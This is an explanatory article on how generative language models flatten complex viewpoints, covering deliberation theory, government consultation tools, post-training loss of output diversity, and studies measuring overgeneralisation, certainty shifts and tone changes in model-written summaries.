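# How generative models oversimplify complex points of view, and what this does to people's reasoning

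## What it means to flatten a point of view

People use generative language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise what a person or a crowd thinks and to answer questions in the role of a particular person or group. *Flattening* is the loss of the conditions, reasons, doubts or internal variety of a view, or of a group's views. It can happen in both uses, even when the output keeps the original position. Researchers have measured this loss in texts far more often than they have measured its effects on readers.

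An invented case shows what can go missing. A town council asks residents whether it should ban begging near schools, and one resident writes back:

> I would support a ban near the schools, but only if the new shelter places open first. Banning it across the whole town would just punish people for being poor. Some of my neighbours say gangs organise the begging. I don't know whether that's true.

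The letter expresses a *perspective*, which is a position together with its holder's reasons, the weight given to each, and any conditions and doubts. The resident supports a limited ban on the condition that shelter comes first. The word "only" shows how much this condition matters, since the resident would rather have no ban than a ban without shelter. A summary could misrepresent the letter in at least four ways.

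| Kind of loss | What a summary might say |
|---|---|
| Conditions dropped | The resident supports a ban on begging near schools. |
| Reasons dropped | The resident supports a ban near schools once shelter places open, and opposes a town-wide ban. |
| Merged with a different view | Residents want begging kept away from schools because it frightens children. |
| Pushed to an extreme | The resident wants beggars, and the gangs behind them, off the streets. |

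Dropping the condition makes a conditional supporter of the ban look like an unconditional one. Dropping the reasons leaves the position accurate, so the damage appears only when the council raises something new. If it proposes fines instead of a ban, readers of the summary couldn't tell that this resident would probably dislike them too. The merged version gives the resident the reason of a neighbour who would want the ban with or without a shelter. The extreme version presents the doubt about gangs as a fact. Exaggeration could just as easily make the resident look like an opponent of every ban.

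Merging different points of view is easy to miss because the people who hold them may want the same thing. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe opinion on the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. The group they call Pragmatists put the local community's need for access first and thought the road met it. Optimists put the environment first and thought the road could help there too, for instance if tourism made more people care about the region. Both groups wanted the road kept open. A report that they agreed would be accurate but a poor guide to what they would do next, because proof of damage to the forest would undercut the Optimists' case and leave most of the Pragmatists' case intact.

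The meanings of single words can merge in the same way. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, calls this "concept collapse" and gives the example of *demokaraasi*, which Wolof speakers in Senegal use with an emphasis on collective security and solidarity. Most English-language texts use "democracy" to mean a choice between competing candidates. If a Wolof speaker praised *demokaraasi*, a model that treated the two as one idea would misreport what the speaker was praising.

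### When a shorter version goes too far

Every summary leaves things out, and this often helps readers. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, a European project that uses language models to simplify official prose for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. One sentence gave life expectancy at birth in Scotland as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. In the simplified version, boys born there could expect to live 77 years and girls 81. The simplification removed the decimals and a technical term but kept the comparison, and few readers would act differently on the two versions.

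*Oversimplification* is flattening that the holder of the view would object to and that would change what a reader concludes. Dropping the resident's condition meets both parts of this definition. The resident wrote "only if" and would object to its removal, and a councillor counting support for a ban that starts before the shelter opens would wrongly include the letter.

Other cuts meet only one part or neither. If a summary left out the remark about gangs, a councillor deciding when the ban should start would make the same decision, and the resident probably wouldn't mind. If the summary said "beggars" where the letter spoke of people who are poor, the resident might well object, but the councillor's count would not change. If the letter had mentioned that some people begging there had turned down a shelter bed, and the summary left this out, the resident might not miss it, but a councillor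 could have used it to question whether more places would help.

Whether a summary flattens the letter depends partly on what the reader wants to know. For a police officer asking what residents have heard about gangs, the remark about gangs is the most useful part of the letter. The same summary can serve the councillor well and mislead the officer, which makes it hard to give the summary a single score. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) warns of a related danger, that AI-written summaries of survey findings can oversimplify when they leave out uncertainty, caveats and the methods behind the results.

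### Why deliberation needs reasons as well as positions

These losses matter a great deal when people use one another's views to make up their own minds. In *deliberation*, people discuss a shared decision, give each other reasons and stay open to changing their preferences. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) distinguishes this from adding up preferences, because people who deliberate reflect, justify themselves to each other and sometimes come to want something different.

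A neighbour who hears only that the resident "supports a ban" on begging can do little more than agree or disagree, which is enough for a vote but not for a discussion. After reading the letter, the neighbour could reply that the shelter has lost its funding, or ask whether a ban near schools punishes poverty any less than a wider one.

*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) explains why such replies can change people's preferences. In their account, preferences rest on values and on beliefs about how the world works. Researchers call these values and beliefs, and the arguments built on them, *considerations*, as distinct from the option someone prefers. New considerations, or a new sense of how they connect, can change the preference. In 2000, a citizens' jury of twelve people spent four days discussing what to do about a road, the Bloomfield Track. At the start, no option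 was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. This shows that preferences can change considerably in four days, though one small jury proves little about discussion in general.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compared several ways of showing people what others thought. Participants said that how far their opinions moved depended on whether they could both see the other people and trace their reasoning. In a version that gave little access to others' views, one participant called the process "opaque" and soon forgot about it, and another wanted to see the opposing arguments so they could make sense of the disagreement. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a measured change in opinion.

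Many theorists of deliberation took full agreement as its ideal result. Critics such as Iris Marion Young and Chantal Mouffe replied that pursuing agreement can silence weaker groups. Dryzek and Niemeyer proposed a less demanding aim, *meta-consensus*, in which people agree on what they are arguing about, which reasons are relevant and how those reasons bear on the options, but may still vote differently. The resident and a neighbour who wants the ban tomorrow would have reached it if both accepted that children's comfort and the lack of shelter matter, and each could explain the other's vote.

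Their most striking example is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado among 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. Neither side changed its values, but the impasse broke when both recognised, in a written agreement, that prevention methods had to suit communities with a range of moral views. The measures included moral education in schools, which the activists still objected to, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians still objected to. A summary saying that the participants agreed on a package, or that they remained divided, would miss how they got there.

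Flechtner (2026) points out in *The Deliberative Deficit* that a group can also agree on a conclusion without sharing any reasoning, which a group score called the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) can detect. A public meeting might back the begging ban unanimously, but that agreement could collapse as soon as the shelter's opening is delayed. No one could predict this from minutes that recorded only positions. Meta-consensus has limits too. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that it always excludes some values and beliefs, and they want people to examine both its content and how the group reached it.

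### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that predicts the next *token*, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In the first stage of training, developers run the model on vast amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The training data for GPT-3, a model from 2020, contained about 500 billion words, which Sharoff equates to some 56,000 years of human reading.

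The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "The resident supports a ban", the candidates might include a full stop, "near" and "provided". Picking among them according to their probabilities is called *sampling*, and it means the same request can produce different answers. When a setting called *temperature* is low, the software nearly always picks the most likely token; raising it gives less likely tokens more of a chance.

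A model straight from this first stage continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* is the later training that shapes how it answers. Often people rate or compare its outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. Sharoff cautions that training gives a model no direct access to the intentions behind a text, only to the traces they leave in the wording. The resident wrote "only if" because the shelter matters to them, but the model has direct access only to those two words.

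A *persona prompt* tells a model to answer as a particular person or as a member of a group, such as a parent who lives next to a primary school. An *embedding* represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Software can use embeddings to sort thousands of comments into clusters, and it may put two letters on the same subject in the same cluster when they differ mainly in an "only if".

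### Where people meet the output

Many people now read machine-written summaries at the top of their search results. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, six in ten said they read them, and another one in ten were not sure whether they had (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

Governments use models on a larger scale, to process replies to public consultations. The UK Department for Transport runs around 55 consultations a year, and a single one can bring in more than 100,000 free-text responses. A new tool that maps each response onto themes cuts the analysis from months to hours, according to *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026). The tool's evaluators warned that a model may do worse on poor English or slang, Computer Weekly reports.

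A second British tool, Consult, comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has published enough detail about the design to trace how it might process the begging letter. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from May 2025, describes the steps. A model first labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then draws topics from batches of responses, combines similar ones, rewords them to remove any stance, and matches each response to the topics it touches. The resident's letter would probably be labelled "agree" and matched to neutral topics such as "shelter provision" and "organised begging". Neither the label nor the topics would record the resident's "only if". The topic "organised begging" would be the same whether the resident asserted, denied or doubted that it was happening.

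Sorting by hand can lose the same things, and Consult leaves the deeper analysis to civil servants, who can go back to the letters. The danger is that a minister sees the count without the letters. DSIT's tests would not reveal what sorting loses, because they check whether the tool picks the right label. In labelling agreement, the tool matched a senior adviser about 85% of the time, much as human labellers did. In labelling themes, it matched the adviser 62% of the time, against 70 to 73% for the two human labellers, who matched each other only 62% of the time. DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections barely affected the ranking of themes. The department is now trying Consult on a few live consultations. Demand exceeds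 capacity, according to the sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), and a rollout across government is due in 2027.

Citizens' assemblies typically bring together 50 to 200 members of the public to work out policy recommendations. Facilitators have to summarize participants' views during the discussion, and afterwards they write summaries for participants, policymakers and the wider public. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) argues that a usable summary must represent minority views faithfully as well as condense the discussion.

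Simulated respondents replace the speaker altogether, with a model answering survey questions as a given kind of person would, sometimes from a few demographic details and sometimes from much more. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe agents that the polling company built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its US panel. Gallup thinks the agents could be useful for testing draft questions, but says it will not base its published population estimates on them. Simulated figures are not always used so carefully. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a statistic on trust in doctors and nurses from Aaru, a start-up that questions AI-generated personas. The article did not at first label the figure as simulated (New Statesman, 2026), so early readers could easily have taken it for an ordinary poll.

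## Why language models favour the typical answer

Suppose the residents of a town hold three views on begging near its schools. Sixty per cent want a ban, 25% oppose one, and 15% would accept a ban only after a new shelter opens. A model trained on letters from all of them could answer a question about the ban a hundred times and give the three views in roughly those proportions. In practice, language models often overrepresent the most common view. The imbalance can come from the training text, from the way a model learns to predict that text, from post-training, or from the way software picks each token. The evidence points mainly to post-training, although critics often blame the prediction stage.

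### What the training text leaves out

Text collected from the web rarely records who wrote it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that when a text does name a group, such as people with impaired vision, the writer may well be an outsider. This weakens the persona prompts they tested.

When writers don't say which group they belong to, a model loses the differences between groups, even if it keeps the overall range of views. Suppose most shelter workers hold the conditional view but don't mention their job in their letters. The model then has nothing to connect the job with the view. If the council asks it to answer as a shelter worker, it may draw on the town's overall mix of views, or on what other people write about shelter workers.

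### Does learning to predict erase minority views?

Developers use a measure of error called *cross-entropy* when training a model to predict text. The mathematics does not support the common claim, which Wang and colleagues also make, that cross-entropy rewards a model for producing the likelier text and so erases variety within groups.

Cross-entropy gives the model a penalty for each token in the training text, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The lower the probability, the larger the penalty. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If each of the town's three views were a single token, the average penalty would depend on the model's probabilities as follows.

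| Probabilities the model gives (ban, no ban, shelter first) | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.94 |
| 81%, 14%, 5% | 1.07 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.85 |

The true proportions give the lowest penalty. A model that put all its probability on the majority view would incur an infinite penalty on the first letter that expressed another view. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) states the general rule that reporting the true distribution is the single best strategy under this kind of score. A perfect predictor, sampled at temperature 1, would therefore reproduce every view in the same proportion as the training text.

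Real models predict imperfectly, and their errors can make their output too varied or too uniform. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models of up to about 70 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer code. They measured *entropy*, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options, and compared it with the models' average penalty on human text, which it should match. Before post-training, entropy was too high, and the gap grew as the text got longer, because one odd token can disrupt everything after it. These models were more prone to incoherence than to repeating a typical answer. Entropy over tokens is only a rough guide to variety of opinion, but the result counts against the idea that prediction alone narrows a model's output. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, lowered entropy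 and made it too low in the largest models.

### How raters' tastes sharpen a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who rate answers for post-training have a *typicality bias*, meaning they favour familiar text more than its quality justifies. To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a model without post-training gave to its wording. When one answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, the odds that raters found it more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times higher.

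The paper then works out what this bias does to a model. It treats a rating as the answer's real quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability, where α is the weight raters give to typicality. Training pushes the model towards high ratings, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The known solution to this problem multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its rating divided by β. The typicality part of the rating then becomes an extra power of the original probability. Among equally good answers, the quality part is the same for all and cancels out, which leaves:

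> new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. Any preference for typical text makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already likely. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, which squares the model's original probabilities.

| View | Original probability | Squared | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban begging near schools | 0.60 | 0.3600 | 81% |
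| No ban | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 14% |
| Ban only after the shelter opens | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 5% |

The views stay in the same order, but the majority view goes from four to sixteen times as likely as the conditional one. If the council took ten answers from the sharpened model, it would have about a 60% chance of never seeing the condition about the shelter.

The formula applies to whole answers, so wording matters too. Suppose supporters of the ban phrase their view in 60 different ways, each with a probability of 1%, while everyone with the conditional view repeats the same slogan. Squaring the probabilities would make the slogan nearly four times as likely as all 60 versions together. Sharpening therefore favours the most familiar wording, even if another view is more common.

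There is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which a real model may not reach. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 and 0.65, but these values can't be used directly in the formula, because the paper measures typicality as an average per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

Besides raters, the training objective is another possible cause. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that this objective can favour a narrow set of answers. This tends to happen under common settings, such as a weak penalty for departing from the original model and equal rewards for all correct answers.

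### How much variety post-training removes

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of small open models. One model in each pair had gone through *alignment*, here meaning training on human or AI preferences, and the other had not. In one task, the researchers used each model to simulate 150 people and asked each simulated person twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. The score measured how much people differed from one another beyond the variation in one person's own answers. Humans scored 15.82, and no model reached that level. Alignment lowered the score by about 0.5, a small amount compared with the human score, so it probably explains only part of the shortfall.

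In the second task, people and models judged which of two animals, or which of two politicians, was more similar to a third. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered it by about 0.08 in the models, though one pair of models went against the trend. People's concepts varied more for politicians than for animals, but the models generally didn't show this difference. The models had 7 billion parameters, and colours and animals are very different subjects from policy, so the results may not apply to larger models or to views on policy.

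Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) later followed a single family of models, Olmo 3, through each stage of training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using copies that the developers had released from every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as percentages of the variety in the original model.

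| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before preference training began, when its developers trained it on about 2.3 million example answers written by just two other models. Instruct started from that narrowed version and regained some variety when it was trained on a broader mix of examples. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter as much as the training method. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety but were much less capable. They solved 50 to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

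Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than a tenth of the loss on one coding test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. No one can make the same split for contested questions, because they have no answer key. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, Think lost 78% of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures can't identify which perspectives disappeared. The loss can also be hard to notice, since the wording of stories became more varied while their meanings became more alike.

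Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it. It also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data, so that pattern came from the examples, regardless of what raters may have preferred.

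Making a model larger does not seem to stop it from favouring the typical answer. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger models gave more varied answers before post-training and less varied ones after it. Adding more post-training examples reduced variety further. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give answers that are more varied than the human data they should match.

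A model can also describe views that it rarely expresses. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models can describe how opinions are distributed but fail to reproduce that distribution when they give one answer at a time, and traces the failure to post-training. Such a model might tell the council that 15% of residents want the shelter first, yet almost never give that answer when speaking as a resident. Zhang and colleagues' remedy asks for several answers with their probabilities, which makes use of the model's ability to describe the distribution.

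### What sampling adds

Temperature changes probabilities in much the same way as typicality bias. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, then rescales the results to total 100%. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 60, 25 and 15% again become about 81, 14 and 5%. If post-training had already squared the original probabilities, squaring them again would give about 97, 3 and 0.4%. The two effects match exactly only when each view is a single token, because the software adjusts a longer answer one token at a time.

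Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. With *top-p sampling*, they keep the most likely tokens until the probabilities reach a set total, and drop the rest. A total of 80% would remove the conditional view, since the other two already add up to 85%. Developers accept this because rare tokens can make a text incoherent. Cao and colleagues describe the result as better quality but less variety.

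Raising the temperature to 2 would exactly undo the squaring in the three-view example, but this works less well in real models because a higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts that called for answers in known proportions. No temperature matched the results of further training, and at 5 one model produced almost no valid answers. Murthy and colleagues also found that temperature did little to bring their simulated groups closer to human variety.

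### Similar answers from different companies

Asking several companies' models adds variety only if the models favour different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, where a score near 1 means that two texts are very close in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when describing iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share sources of training data or train on text from other models, but they could not check this.

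These similarity scores make the models look more alike than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river might score as similar to one comparing it to a thief because both are short texts about time. Between 20 and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported did so two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all of the similarity they found.

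The repetition persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. A council that got matching advice about begging from three companies' chatbots would be unwise to count it as three independent opinions.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, though, so the models may partly reflect a human habit. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but left the responses out of the comparison because they suspected AI had written most of them.

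## Summaries of a single text: lost conditions, scope and tone

When a model summarises a letter or an article, the text already contains a view, but the summary can still lose the limits that the writer put on a claim. Researchers have measured this best in summaries of scientific papers, which usually state their sample and findings.

### How a claim gets broader

Suppose a school reports on its new street wardens:

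> Of the 80 parents who answered our survey, 50 said they felt safer after the wardens started last spring.

Leaving out the numbers gives "Parents felt safer after the wardens started", which omits the 30 parents who didn't say so. Changing the tense gives "Parents feel safer with wardens", which is no longer limited to one school in one spring. Turning the description into advice gives "Schools should employ wardens", although the school recommended nothing. Someone who reads only this last version can't tell what the survey found.

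*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for these three changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The paper uses the linguists' term *generic* for a present-tense claim about a whole category, with no number or word such as "some" to limit it. The table gives a real example of each change.

| Change | Original abstract | Model's summary |
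|---|---|---|
| Quantified to generic | At two stated doses, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes (Llama 3.3). |
| Past to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Coffee "does not significantly increase" early heartbeats (ChatGPT-3.5). |
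| Description to advice | The findings have "immediate implications for government communicators". | Government communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs" (Claude 2). |

The dulaglutide summary leaves out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo. It also calls the drug safe, which the abstract's conclusion does not.

### How often models broaden scientific claims

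An *overgeneralisation* is a claim in a summary that is broader than the one in its source. To count them, Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Two coders marked each abstract and each summary as "generalised" if it reported results in at least one of the three broad forms. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, marked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

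Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalised. When asked simply to summarise all 100, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 generalised summaries, so its overgeneralisation rate was 45%. The next table gives this rate for several models under three prompts. One asked only for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

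| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | not tested | not tested |

The study's headline range of 26 to 73% covers only the three worst models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3. It also measures how broad the claims are, not whether they are true, and a broad claim may be correct. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's news item about the study, reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, which is a broader claim than the study's result.

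The coding can also miss overgeneralisation. An abstract that already contains one broad claim counts as generalised, so a summary that broadens the abstract's other claims does not change the score. Of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals, 88 already contained a broad claim, so the measure could detect overgeneralisation only in summaries of the other 12.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared three of the models with human experts who had summarised the same 100 full medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a summary being generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Because this is a ratio of odds, the difference in frequency is smaller. If 20% of the experts' summaries had been generalised, for example, the models' figure would be about 55%, which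 is less than three times as many. The models would probably compare better with writers in university press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate.

Asking models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised summary (odds ratio 1.90), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who keep thinking of an elephant because they are trying not to, but they did not test that explanation. The prompt included nothing about scope, so a model could broaden a claim without introducing anything plainly false.

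Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised summary by 76%. Newer models generally did worse than older ones. Compared with the original abstracts, the odds were about 2.6 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, but 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for Llama 3.3. The Claude models, old and new, did not differ significantly from the abstracts. A model's developer therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as its age.

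### Tests on newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee finished collecting summaries in March 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models they tested. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested later models for a related change, where a claim sounds more or less certain after it is rewritten. GPT-5.4-mini compared each pair of texts and was not told which was the original. Its judgements matched the average of 129 human raters better than a typical rater's did, though the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

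The researchers asked models to rewrite single scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times*.

| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |

Opus, the largest Claude model tested, did better than Haiku, the smallest, but GPT-5.4 did no better overall than its smallest version. GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain, so not every model tends to overstate certainty. The same judge flagged changes in 24% of cases when it compared journalists' news reports with the findings. This is only a rough comparison, because the journalists had different information and aims.

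Models changed the certainty of 38 to 64% of findings even when asked only to paraphrase them, without the newspaper style that invites confident wording. In tasks on whole abstracts, including summaries, the five smaller models changed 15 to 25% of the claims and raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned most towards raising it, although earlier Claude models had stayed closest to their sources in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. Belem and colleagues have not fully checked their method for whole documents against human judgement.

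The two studies differ on the effect of temperature. Belem and colleagues found 9 to 20% more distortion when the software always picked the most likely token, mostly because it made more claims sound more certain. This would make sense if the most likely wording is also the most familiar and confident. Peters and Chin-Yee found less distortion at low temperature, but they used other models and looked at tense and scope. Both results could be right, so a low temperature is not a dependable safeguard.

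Rewriting a text repeatedly can overstate its certainty more than rewriting it once. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it made 20% of them sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. Something similar might happen when a council summarises summaries of its letters.

Using a larger model may not solve the problem. *When Less is More* (2026) reports that larger models keep the gist of a text they compress but are less sensitive than smaller ones to its finer relations. In one example, a text calls the dwarves funny, "except maybe Thorin", and the compressed version makes the dwarves the exception. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that agents also dropped important qualifications when asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because the question presupposes a winner.

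Other models can overlook the change. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made single changes to 80 passages, such as "some" to "all", and asked four models whether the meaning was the same. The rate at which they wrongly approved the changes rose by 23 to 60 percentage points when another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences. One judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rejected a change from "often" to "always" in the original passage, then approved it in the reworded one as a "minor" shift. The rewording may also have changed the meaning in other ways, so the surrounding prose is not the only possible cause of the increase. The judges were much stricter when given a checklist of things to compare, including frequency and certainty. Belem and colleagues' judge looked specifically for certainty, so it should be less prone to this mistake.

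### How people and models read generic claims

A generic summary such as "statins reduce heart attacks" does little harm if everyone reads it as "statins reduced heart attacks in the people studied". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether people read generics this way. They recruited 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, and also ran ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 50 times each. Participants saw 18 research conclusions, each written as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". On five-point scales, they rated how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people. The table shows how the other groups' ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's.

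| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A researcher who writes a generic claim may therefore mean something narrower than a lay reader takes from it. Laypeople also read past-tense claims as applying much more widely than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a summary in the past tense may still lead them to overgeneralise. One weakness of the ratings is that someone might score a sentence as broad without believing that the finding applies so widely.

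The researchers also asked people and ChatGPT-5 how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred a generic statement without a qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement in 52% of its answers, sometimes explaining that hedging could "dilute the message".

Peters and colleagues suggest that models produce so many generics because they overrate them. DeepSeek's answers make this doubtful, because it rated generics as applying more widely than any other group did but chose one as the best wording only 4% of the time. A model's ratings may be a poor predictor of how it will write a summary.

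### Changes of tone and emphasis

A summary can keep a claim's scope and still change the impression it leaves. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The score for *framing change* is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

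> φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

Here n is the number of summaries, Σ adds up the results for all of them, and I equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A second score measures whether a summary gives too much weight to the opening of a text. The researchers split each source into thirds and used embeddings to measure how similar the summary was to each part. A summary counts as biased towards the opening if its similarity to the first third beats its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05:

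> ψ = (1/n) × Σ I(similarity to beginning > similarity to middle + 0.05)

With similarities of 0.86 and 0.80, for example, a summary would count as biased; with 0.86 and 0.83 it would not.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Opening favoured, reviews | Opening favoured, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
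| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

The averages are 21.86% for tone and 5.94% for the opening. Models rarely turned praise into criticism or the reverse, doing so in at most 4% of reviews and fewer than 1% of interviews. More often, a positive review became neutral, or an interview moved between neutral and negative.

Some of these changes may be labelling errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which matched customers' star ratings for 92% of reviews in a separate check. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, they alone would make the two labels differ about 15% of the time, close to the published rates for three of the models on reviews. The errors are probably related, so their real effect should be smaller, but the published rates include it. In one example, a customer calls a tablet fun and useful, complains about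 its storage and battery, and returns it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but a human reader might well call both negative.

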